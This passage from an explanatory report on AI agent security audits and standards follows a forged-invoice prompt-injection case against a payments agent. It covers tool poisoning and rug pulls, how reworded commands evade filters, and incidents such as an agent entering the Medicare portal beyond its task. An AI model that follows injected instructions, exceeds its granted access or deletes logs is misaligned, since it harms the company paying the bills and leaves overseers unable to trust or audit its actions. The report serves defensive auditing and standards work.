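A company may need both formats. An engineer would use the trace to follow one task through the agent's loop, while a security team would use OCSF to compare the agent's activity with everything else on the network. Neither format makes a log tamper-evident by itself. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that the identifiers in existing tracing systems would need extensions for identity, delegation and the state of a permission.

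### Verifiable Conversation Transcript

A chatbot user can edit an earlier prompt or ask for a different answer, which creates more than one version of the conversation, but an ordinary log has only one sequence of events. *VCT*, a June 2026 research paper, describes a system called Verifiable Conversation Transcript that keeps all the versions.

The system stores each prompt and its answer as one unit, along with the model's settings, information about any files, the time and a hash of the previous unit. When the user edits a prompt or regenerates an answer, the system starts a new branch from the earlier unit and keeps the old branch. It combines the hashes at the ends of all branches into one hash for the conversation, and the hashes of all conversations into one hash for the account. The user and the server both sign the account's hash.

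The combined hashes form Merkle trees, which make it possible to prove that an item belongs to a large collection without disclosing the rest. Proving that a conversation is one of 1,000 in an account takes about ten hashes.

When the system deletes a conversation, it replaces the conversation's hash with one computed from the old hash, a deletion label and the time. The system can then erase the text while the account keeps evidence that the conversation existed. A user's devices can also compare the signed account hashes they have received to detect whether a server gave them different histories.

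A third party can check exchanges without access to the account. The user selects some exchanges, the system arranges them in a separate chain, and the user and server sign its final hash. The recipient can recompute the chain and detect whether anyone changed, moved or removed an exchange after the signing. But a user who wanted to blame the model could leave out the exchange in which it gave a warning, and the signatures would still be valid.

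The measured overhead is low. In a Python prototype, the main cryptographic operations took from under a millisecond to a few milliseconds. For 21 KB of text, the security data increased storage by 0.9%. These figures don't include the work of giving every user a signing key and protecting those keys.

Neither the user nor the server can secretly rewrite the signed history alone. Together they could sign a false one, so an auditor has to trust that at least one of them was honest. If one company runs both the agent and its conversation store, it would hold both keys, and the second signature would add little. The auditor also has to trust that each public key belongs to the party named. The paper does not cover stolen keys or key replacement.

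Two other features fit agents poorly. The unit has no separate field for a tool call or its result, so an agent's program would have to put them in the prompt and the answer. The system records a prompt only after the server returns a valid answer, so a hostile message that made the server fail would not appear in the transcript.

### An audit in six steps

Kasselman and colleagues recommend judging compliance by comparing logs and other evidence with the company's own policy, and leave the policy's content to the company. An auditor who did only this would pass an agent that followed a careless policy. A fuller audit of the accounts-payable agent could have six steps.

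The auditor first makes an inventory of the agent's tools, permissions, models and memory stores. The auditor can start from the company's own list, but it may omit tools, such as a connector that an employee installed without telling anyone. Network traffic and the authorisation server's record of issued tokens can reveal these missing tools.

Second, the auditor reviews the design. For each consequential action, the auditor traces the tool call back to every source of text that could influence it and notes who can write to each source. For `create_payment`, these sources include the mailbox, which anyone can write to. The auditor then checks whether a rule outside the model compares the account number with the supplier's record, and whether the agent can pay in a way that bypasses the rule.

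Next, the auditor reconciles the agent's log with the payments service's log for the same period. The service has to send its log directly to the auditor, because the company could alter a copy.

| Agent's log | Service's log | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to 0932 | Payment to 0932 | The records agree |
| No record | Payment to 7716 | Someone used a stolen token, or the agent's program failed to log the call |
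| Payment to 0932 | Payment to 7716 | Someone altered the request or one of the logs |
| Payment to 0932 | No record | The payment never arrived, or the service's log is incomplete |
| Payment to 7716 | Payment to 7716 | The records agree, but the account is wrong |

The last row lists a fraudulent payment for invoice 4471. Both logs record the payment accurately and match each other, so the auditor also has to check the supplier's record to find the fraud.

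In the fourth step, the auditor alters stored turns in a test copy, as in the tests for the draft clauses on conversational integrity, and checks whether the system detects the change before the next model call. The auditor should also alter the log itself and delete its most recent record, because a hash chain alone can't reveal that the last record is missing. For each change, the auditor notes whether the system stopped and whether the alarm reached a person rather than an unread mailbox.

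The fifth step consists of injection tests, and the sixth is a report on the risk that remains.

### How much do 300 clean trials show?

Suppose the auditor sends the agent 300 hostile emails and it resists them all. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the agent fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

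(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 trials the bound is about 1%, which means an agent that failed 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300.

| Trials | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

A 1% bound may not be reassuring for payments. If 1,000 similar emails reached the agent in a year, the result would be consistent with up to about ten fraudulent payments.

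The calculation also requires the trials to be independent, and repeated trials of one email provide little information about others. Suppose the auditor tries 30 different emails ten times each. If each email either always works or never does, the 300 trials provide only 30 independent results, and the bound is close to 10%.

An adaptive attacker also violates the assumption. The bound applies to emails drawn at random from the same collection as the test emails, but an attacker searches for one that works and reuses it. Suppose one wording in 1,000 deceives the agent every time. A test with 300 random wordings would miss it about 74% of the time. An attacker who found it could then succeed with every email, even though the failure rate estimated from the test was below 1%. Similarly, in CAISI's hijacking test, attacks written for the model exposed weaknesses that ready-made attacks had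 missed.

More random trials would not solve this problem, so the auditor should also give skilled testers a fixed amount of time to attack the agent, let them see its responses, and report whether they found a working attack and how many attempts it took. This result has no simple statistical bound, but the testers act more like the attacker the company is worried about.

The final report should state the test conditions along with the numbers. For this agent, an entry might read: "The agent had no failures on 300 emails from a fixed collection. Two testers found two working attacks in five days. Neither attack caused a payment, because the payee rule held both transfers." The report should also list the versions of the model, tools and policy tested, and any access the auditor didn't get, such as to the service's own log. Someone at the company with authority over payments then has to accept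 the remaining risk or pay to reduce it.

### Full transcripts and privacy

The auditor needs the full conversation to explain the payment, but that conversation may contain other suppliers' bank details, employees' private messages and confidential contracts. A complete archive of an agent's context would also be valuable to a thief. Each of the available compromises reduces this risk but weakens the audit somewhat.

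One option is to put only a hash of the conversation in the shared log and keep the text in a store that the company controls. Kühlewind and Birkholz want future specifications to allow this. An auditor with permission can read the text and confirm that it matches the hash. Anyone who can read the log can still see that an interaction took place and when. If the company has deleted the text, an auditor can't recover it from the hash.

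If a copy of the email survives, for example in the clerk's mailbox, the auditor can hash it and compare the result with the log. If the company added a random value before hashing, deleting that value makes the deletion more thorough but also makes this check impossible.

Encryption is more useful when the company knows in advance who may need the records. The company can then encrypt the sensitive parts for a particular auditor, so the staff who run the log can't read them. The shared identifier that links records also needs protection, because services can use it to track an agent, and indirectly its user, across services. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting it or using a different identifier for each service. Kasselman and colleagues point to existing advice to log an access token's identifier or hash instead of the token itself.

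Redaction removes only the private parts of a record. Slides for the IETF's 126th meeting propose storing agent sessions in vCon, a format for recorded conversations, and describe removing a single reasoning entry that contains personal data while keeping the rest. The redacted record remains verifiable only if the signature covers a separate hash for each entry or the company signs the record again. The auditor also has to trust whoever chose the entries to remove. In the invoice case, an automatic redaction tool might well remove the bank account number in the email, and with it the explanation for the payment.

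Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping conversation records for at least 12 months, twice the AI Act's minimum for logs, but note that companies must balance retention against the duty to minimise personal data. A company could keep the hashes and the seven audit fields for years but delete the full text sooner, except for conversations that led to a payment or a complaint.

### Rules for auditors

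An audit also depends on the auditor's competence and independence. The version of California's AB 1405 that legislators considered in 2025 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and would have let people report misconduct by enrolled auditors. Rules like these don't specify how an agent must behave when it reads a forged email or how many attacks an auditor must try, so an enrolled auditor could still approve the accounts-payable agent after reading only its policy documents.

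## Which security standards have been proposed for agents?

In December 2026, an auditor who wanted to test the accounts-payable agent against a published standard would find mostly plans, advice and lists of risks. One private scheme, AIUC-1, already certifies agents, but the company that wrote it also runs the tests.

### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI, the NIST centre that ran the hijacking test, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. The initiative leaves industry to write most of the standards. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, CAISI will support industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies, encourage open-source protocols for agents, and advance research on agent security and identity.

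According to its project page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines to inform the industry's standards. It also develops security evaluations, partly to help consumers compare agents. A shared evaluation could help the company with the accounts-payable agent more than another general guideline would, because published attack rates currently depend on each tester's choice of attacks and definition of success.

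The initiative began with consultations, which set no requirements. Responses to its request for information on agent security were due on 9 March, and comments on NIST's concept paper about agent identity were due on 2 April. Listening sessions on what prevents particular sectors from adopting AI were to start in April. Their subject shows that the initiative seeks wider adoption as well as better security, and these aims can conflict. If the company telephones a supplier before every payment to a new account, its agent becomes safer but saves less work.

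### COSIS and the two missing overlays

COSIS, NIST's project to adapt its SP 800-53 controls to AI through overlays, could give an auditor something closer to a checklist. An overlay can specify which controls apply to one kind of system, how to fill in their blanks and how to interpret their wording. For example, an agent overlay could fill the blank in SI-10, the input validation control, with "text returned by tools". It could also require logs to record which message each tool-call argument came from.

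NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* lists five planned overlays. One covers single agents and another covers multi-agent systems. The other three cover generative assistants, predictive AI and AI developers.

NIST published a concept paper for the whole project on 14 August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay on 8 January 2026. It asked for comments on the outline by 13 February to consider for a first public draft. As of 2 December 2026, the page listed no draft of any overlay and no outline for either agent overlay.

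The latest entry on the page, dated 20 October, records a new name for the project, which NIST had called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). The change follows the 29 September executive order that also gave the Cyber AI Profile its new name. NIST did not alter documents it had already issued, so the concept paper still has the old name.

### The joint guidance of six cyber agencies

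Official advice on agents is more developed. In May 2026, ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which sorts the risks into five categories and illustrates each with an invented scenario.

| Category | What can go wrong | The agencies' scenario, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker uses its identity | An attacker takes over a minor tool of a procurement agent and uses the agent's broad access to approve payments |
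| Design and configuration | Insecure choices at set-up leave openings | A support agent relies on permissions that the system checked only at start-up, so a compromised component can reach customers' accounts |
| Behaviour | The agent acts in ways its designers did not intend | An insider asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them |
| Structural | Faults spread through connected agents and tools | Overloaded agents accept each other's false outputs, and one of them picks a hostile tool |
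| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an action | Several agents wrongly approve a payment, and their separate logs hide which one made the mistake |

In both the procurement scenario and the invoice 4471 fraud, the attacker uses an agent's genuine authority to make a payment, and the audit log looks normal because the agent acted under its own identity.

The agencies recommend keeping a list of approved tools and versions and regularly checking that they are still secure. They also want tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. They advise operators to check tool outputs for malicious instructions. These measures would make tool poisoning harder, but they could miss a rug pull that keeps the old version number.

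The agencies' main rule on approval is that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need a person's consent. The agent also shouldn't carry out high-impact actions without prior approval, and a person should review a request to delete logs before the agent acts on it. The company still has to decide what counts as high impact. If it set the threshold at €5,000, the thief's €1,840 payment would go through without review.

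The agencies want agents to run where they can't write to the logs. They also recommend recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. Such a log would show that the agent read the forged email, although it might not connect the email to the account number.

To protect conversational integrity, the agencies recommend cryptographic signatures on authorised commands, integrity checks on task definitions, and checks that messages are intact and fresh. A freshness check detects when an attacker resends an old message. The guidance doesn't explicitly mention the stored conversation history, so a company could follow it closely and still miss an insider who changes 0932 to 7716 there between two model calls.

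The document contains more than 100 recommendations but no criteria for judging whether they have been met. An assessor could easily test whether an agent can write to its own logs, but it would be much harder to test whether a company has followed the advice to "validate context to ensure the system correctly interprets intent".

Much like the defenders of technology-neutral controls, ASD's ACSC and its partners want companies to handle agents within their existing security frameworks. But they describe the relevant standards as immature and warn that small changes in wording can alter the results of current evaluations. They advise companies to assume, until standards and evaluations improve, that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which, read strictly, excludes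 an agent that pays suppliers on its own.

About seven weeks after the agencies published this advice, an OpenAI agent that was looking up medical spending got into the Medicare portal. The task probably looked low-risk to the people who set it, so a company judging the risk has to consider what the agent can reach as well as the task itself.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agents in January 2026. It recommends limiting an agent's access to tools and requiring human approval at important points.

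### OWASP's ten risks for agents

The security non-profit OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), links six of the ten risks to a named incident.

| Risk | Meaning | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01, agent goal hijack | Hostile text redirects the agent | EchoLeak |
| ASI02, tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
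| ASI03, identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act beyond its intended scope | None named |
| ASI04, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component that the agent loads while running | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05, unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run an attacker's code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06, memory and context poisoning | Planted content changes the agent's later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
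| ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | None named |
| ASI08, cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated systems | None named |
| ASI09, human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve a harmful action | None named |
| ASI10, rogue agents | The agent conceals its actions or pursues something nobody asked for | Replit |

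The forged email about invoice 4471 doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. It resembles goal hijack, but the agent's goal was still to pay the invoice. Context poisoning fits too, since the thief's account number was false information in the context. This ambiguity does little harm in a list meant to help designers think of threats, but in a standard, one assessor might look for a safeguard that another doesn't.

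### The 2026 list for language model applications

OWASP also keeps an older list for applications that use language models, with the latest edition dated 3 August (OWASP, 2026). A company with an agent needs both lists. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary, explains that the older list now covers models that serve as components of an application, while the agentic list covers models that act through tools and keep memory between sessions.

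Earlier editions relied on the judgement of practitioners. For 2026, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public sources, mainly vulnerability databases, and used automatic classifiers to sort the 6,639 that contained enough detail. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. According to ReversingLabs, another security vendor, the project's leaders worried that a single year of noisy data could override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, so they chose a weight that could move an entry when the incidents and the vote differed widely but could not change the list as a whole.

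Two risks ranked very differently in the practitioner vote and the incident data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation, meaning false or misleading output that a person or system then acts on, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents. In the final list, prompt injection stayed first and misinformation rose from ninth to seventh.

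OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injections to security teams fighting them hard, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if victims didn't notice attacks or had no reason to publish them. A company that lost €1,840 to a forged invoice would probably tell its bank and perhaps the police, not a vulnerability database. The record therefore covers flaws in software products better than fraud against the companies that use them.

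The evidence is more consistent for excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. It rose from sixth place to third, and Invicti reports that both the vote and the incidents supported the change. OWASP recommends giving agents fewer tools, with fewer functions and narrower permissions. More generally, it advises expecting attackers to fool the model and building the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when they do. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached much the same conclusion.

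### Why a risk list is not a standard

A standard has to state what a system must do, which systems it covers and how an assessor decides whether they comply. A risk list such as the OWASP Top 10 names what might go wrong, including prompt injection, and suggests remedies, so a system cannot conform to it. If the company installed a filter for suspicious phrases and announced that it had "addressed the OWASP Top 10", nobody could show that the claim was false, even though the filter would let the forged email through.

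Risk lists can still gain force when other documents cite them. Earlier versions of PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, cited OWASP's guidance as an example of good practice for secure programming, and card companies contractually require merchants to follow PCI DSS. A customer could similarly write the agentic list into a contract, but the two sides would have to agree on what counts as adequate protection against each risk.

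OWASP has tried to get companies to apply its work. When the agentic list launched, Sotiropoulos and colleagues announced an "Agentic Adoption Challenge" that would offer participants recognition and certification. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OWASP released a maturity framework in June 2026 to help organisations bring their governance up to the level their agents require. The new list for language model applications has an appendix that maps its risks to nine other frameworks, including the AI Controls Matrix.

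### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published the AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. It has 243 control objectives in 18 areas, such as identity, logging, supply chains and model security. The alliance based it on an earlier matrix for cloud services, which many customers already use to question their suppliers. A company can complete the accompanying questionnaire itself and publish the answers in the alliance's registry.

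A self-assessment is cheap and gives customers written claims they can hold a supplier to. But those claims reflect what the supplier believes, or wants others to believe, about its controls. The accounts-payable company could truthfully answer that it restricts its agent's permissions and logs its actions, but it was already doing both when it paid the thief.

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 goes further by requiring tests. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a private firm that also sells insurance for AI agents. Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC authorised, attributes the standard to a consortium of more than 60 security leaders from large companies. TechIntelPro's *UiPath Achieves First AIUC-1 Certification for AI Agent Security* lists Stanford, MIT, the Cloud Security Alliance, the research organisation MITRE and the law firm Orrick among its contributors.

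According to the Cloud Security Alliance, certification begins with AIUC's staff helping the applicant close gaps in its policies, operations and technology. AIUC then attacks the system in realistic scenarios, testing for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and other failures. Finally, an auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the system conforms. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* estimates that an organisation that already has AI governance may need only five to ten weeks.

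Control D004, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, requires companies to have outside experts test an agent's tool calls at least every three months. The experts look for unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's intended scope. The company must keep records of the experts' qualifications and independence.

D004 is much more specific than the corresponding clauses in the general standards, but the result for invoice 4471 would depend on how testers read it. The company had authorised the agent to pay suppliers, so one tester might not count the payment as unauthorised. Another might decide that accepting a new bank account from an email was beyond the agent's scope. The rule would be clearer if the company had to list such decisions before the test.

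Quarterly tests suit agents better than an annual audit, but if a company switched models the day after a test, the new model could run untested for almost three months. The company could avoid this by repeating the test whenever it changed the model, tools or permissions.

UiPath, which sells automation software, holds a certificate. Fieldguide (2026), whose software serves auditors and advisers, announced its own on 6 May after an audit by Schellman. The company describes it as validation that its agents "operate safely" in demanding work, but the certificate shows only that the agents met the standard's requirements under the conditions of the audit. A buyer would need the test report to learn which attacks the testers tried and how many succeeded.

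The number of auditors is growing. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as auditors alongside Schellman. But AIUC writes the standard, helps applicants prepare, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Under ISO's rules for certifying management systems, a certification body may not certify a system on which it has advised the company, because it would be judging its own advice.

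Credit ratings give a reason for concern, because companies that issued debt paid the agencies that rated it, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business creates the opposite incentive, since AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This argument has some force, but only for harm that AIUC's policies cover and only for the share of losses that AIUC bears itself. For example, an insurer of the accounts-payable company might cover the stolen €1,840 but not the harm to an outsider, such as the owner of a portal that an agent broke into.

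### The proposals compared

The table also includes the proposals on identity and runtime checks. Kasselman and colleagues wrote the IETF draft, which a working group later took over. AARM is a specification for checking an agent's actions before they run.

| Document and issuer | Date and status | Force | Tool calls | Conversational integrity | Test included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COSIS agent overlays, NIST | Planned; no draft by 2 December 2026 | None yet | No control text yet | No control text yet | No |
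| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six agencies | Published May 2026 | Official advice | Approved tools and versions; human consent for high-impact actions | Signed commands and message checks; no explicit mention of stored history | No |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications, OWASP | Published December 2025 | None | A risk (ASI02) | A risk (ASI06 and ASI07) | No |
| Top 10 for LLM Applications, OWASP | Published August 2026 | None | A risk (excessive agency) | Partly, under prompt injection | No |
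| AIUC-1, AIUC | In use by May 2026 | Private; binding only by contract | Outside tests at least every three months | Tests for prompt injection | Yes |
| Agent identity draft, IETF working group | Working-group draft by September 2026 | None | Identity, permission and audit records | Tamper-evident logs, but not the context itself | No |
| Agent Control Standard, OWASP | Launched May 2026; parts unfinished | None | A check before each call | A check when the agent stores a memory | None on its early roadmap |
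| AARM, CSAI Foundation | Proposed February 2026; adopted April 2026 | None | Six mandatory requirements | Tracks earlier actions and data in a session | Yes |

Only AIUC-1 and AARM include a test, and both come from industry. AARM's test checks whether a forbidden action runs, and AIUC-1's D004 checks for tool calls that exceed the agent's authority. Neither requires the assessor to change a digit in a stored conversation and check whether the system detects it, although this test would take little effort and have a clear result.

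The table contains no formal standards. The six agencies list ETSI's EN 304 223 among their further resources, but it isn't specific to agents.

### Standards now or later?

The main argument for moving quickly is that companies are already building incompatible systems, and each year of delay adds more that someone will later have to convert. When it launched its initiative, NIST warned of a "fragmented ecosystem" if people can't rely on agents to work securely with each other and with outside services. OWASP and Microsoft already have separate specifications abbreviated ACS, and the IETF draft and MCP identify callers differently. A payments service that needs to identify the calling agent has to choose one of these two methods or support both.

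The argument for waiting is that an early standard may lock in a method that turns out to be weak. For example, the six agencies' guidance recommends filters for prompt injection, but Giovanny and colleagues found that attackers can get past some filters by rewording a command. A weak filter does little harm as one item in a long list of advice, but if a standard made it mandatory, companies could spend their budget on it instead of on something better, and they would keep it to pass the audit.

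Formal procedures also move more slowly than the technology. ISO normally allows about three years to develop a standard. The first version of MCP appeared in November 2024, and by July 2026 its maintainers had removed sessions from the protocol. A formal standard begun at MCP's launch could still have been in draft then, with guidance on securing sessions that the protocol no longer used.

Both problems are smaller if a standard specifies the result and leaves the method open. For example, the rule "An account number found only in unverified text shall not determine a payment" would have made sense in 2024 and does not depend on MCP, filters or any particular model. A standard for message formats has to specify the format itself, because two products must use the same one to work together. Delay is therefore more harmful for formats than for defences, and choosing too early is more harmful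 for defences.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, has a more basic objection, which ReversingLabs reports in its article on the 2026 list. He argues that nobody can review and approve an agent's behaviour in advance, as they can a conventional program, because the agent produces its behaviour anew each time it runs. He wants systems that detect failures quickly, find the cause and adapt, rather than more gates and approval steps.

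A payee rule limits which payments can happen, whatever the model writes. Maccherone is right that an assessor can't review an agent's future actions, but the rule doesn't require anyone to predict them. Dave Hayes of the identity company FusionAuth says in the same article that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is not. Fast feedback is a better answer for mistakes that a company can undo, such as a badly worded draft, than for this theft, because the thief could withdraw the €1,840 before anyone had learned from the failure.

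### Vendors as authors

Many of the people who write these documents work for companies that sell agent security. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology suppliers contributed to the agentic list. Some endorsements published with the list also promote the endorser's products. For example, the security company HUMAN praised the list and, in the same statement, recommended its AgenticTrust product for verifying what agents intend to do.

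Michael Bargury's roles overlap more than most. He is Zenity's technology chief, co-created the Agent Control Standard, and sat on the expert board that reviewed the agentic list. Zenity's products could help customers implement the standard. OWASP's release announcing the standard's donation quoted him on the need to limit what a fooled agent can reach. It also named the security company WitnessAI as a new gold sponsor and quoted WitnessAI's chief executive in support of the standard.

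None of this shows that the advice is wrong. People at these companies see attacks that others don't, and government experts with nothing to sell also advise limiting what a fooled agent can do. The review board for the agentic list included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Bias is more likely to affect what a document leaves out than what it recommends. For example, a vendor has little reason to mention that the targeted company could stop the invoice fraud with a few lines of code that compare the payee with the supplier's record.

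Evidence from outside the profession helps correct such bias. Without the incident data, OWASP might not have noticed how much practitioners underrated misinformation, which a security product may not fix.

### Did earlier certificates reduce incidents?

Supporters of agent certification can point to Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme that began in 2014. It requires five basic safeguards: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, user access control and malware protection. At the basic level, a company answers a questionnaire that an outside body reviews. At the "Plus" level, an assessor also tests the company's systems.

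The UK government reports that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. The certificate may not have caused all of this difference, because companies that volunteer for a security scheme probably have more careful managers and better-kept computers, and might have made fewer claims anyway. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare similar companies with and without the certificate, or the same companies before and after certification.

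Cyber Essentials also covers protections that are easier to standardize. An assessor can check whether a company has installed an update, and the same update protects every company that installs it. Resistance to prompt injection varies between models, tasks and attackers, so a similar certificate for agents might not produce a similar result. The closest equivalent would be a small set of controls outside the model, such as narrow permissions and a check on payees.

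Merchants can't easily avoid PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, but passing its assessment doesn't guarantee that they can stop an attacker with a valid login. The US retailer Target passed in September 2013. Starting that November, thieves who had entered its network with a supplier's credentials took about 40 million card numbers from its tills. Target's certificate described its systems only as they were at the time of the assessment.

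Card companies have tended to argue in such cases that the breached merchant no longer complied when the attack happened. That may often be true, since a merchant can change its network the day after the assessor leaves. But if investigators look for a lapse only after a breach, they will usually find one, and the breach will never count as evidence against the standard. A fair comparison would also count how many merchants without breaches had lapsed.

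Insurance could provide part of the missing evidence for agents. AIUC and other insurers could publish the number of claims per thousand insured agents, separately for certified and uncertified ones, along with what each agent could do. A fair comparison would match certified agents that pay invoices with uncertified agents that also pay invoices, because agents that only draft replies would lead to few claims with or without a certificate.
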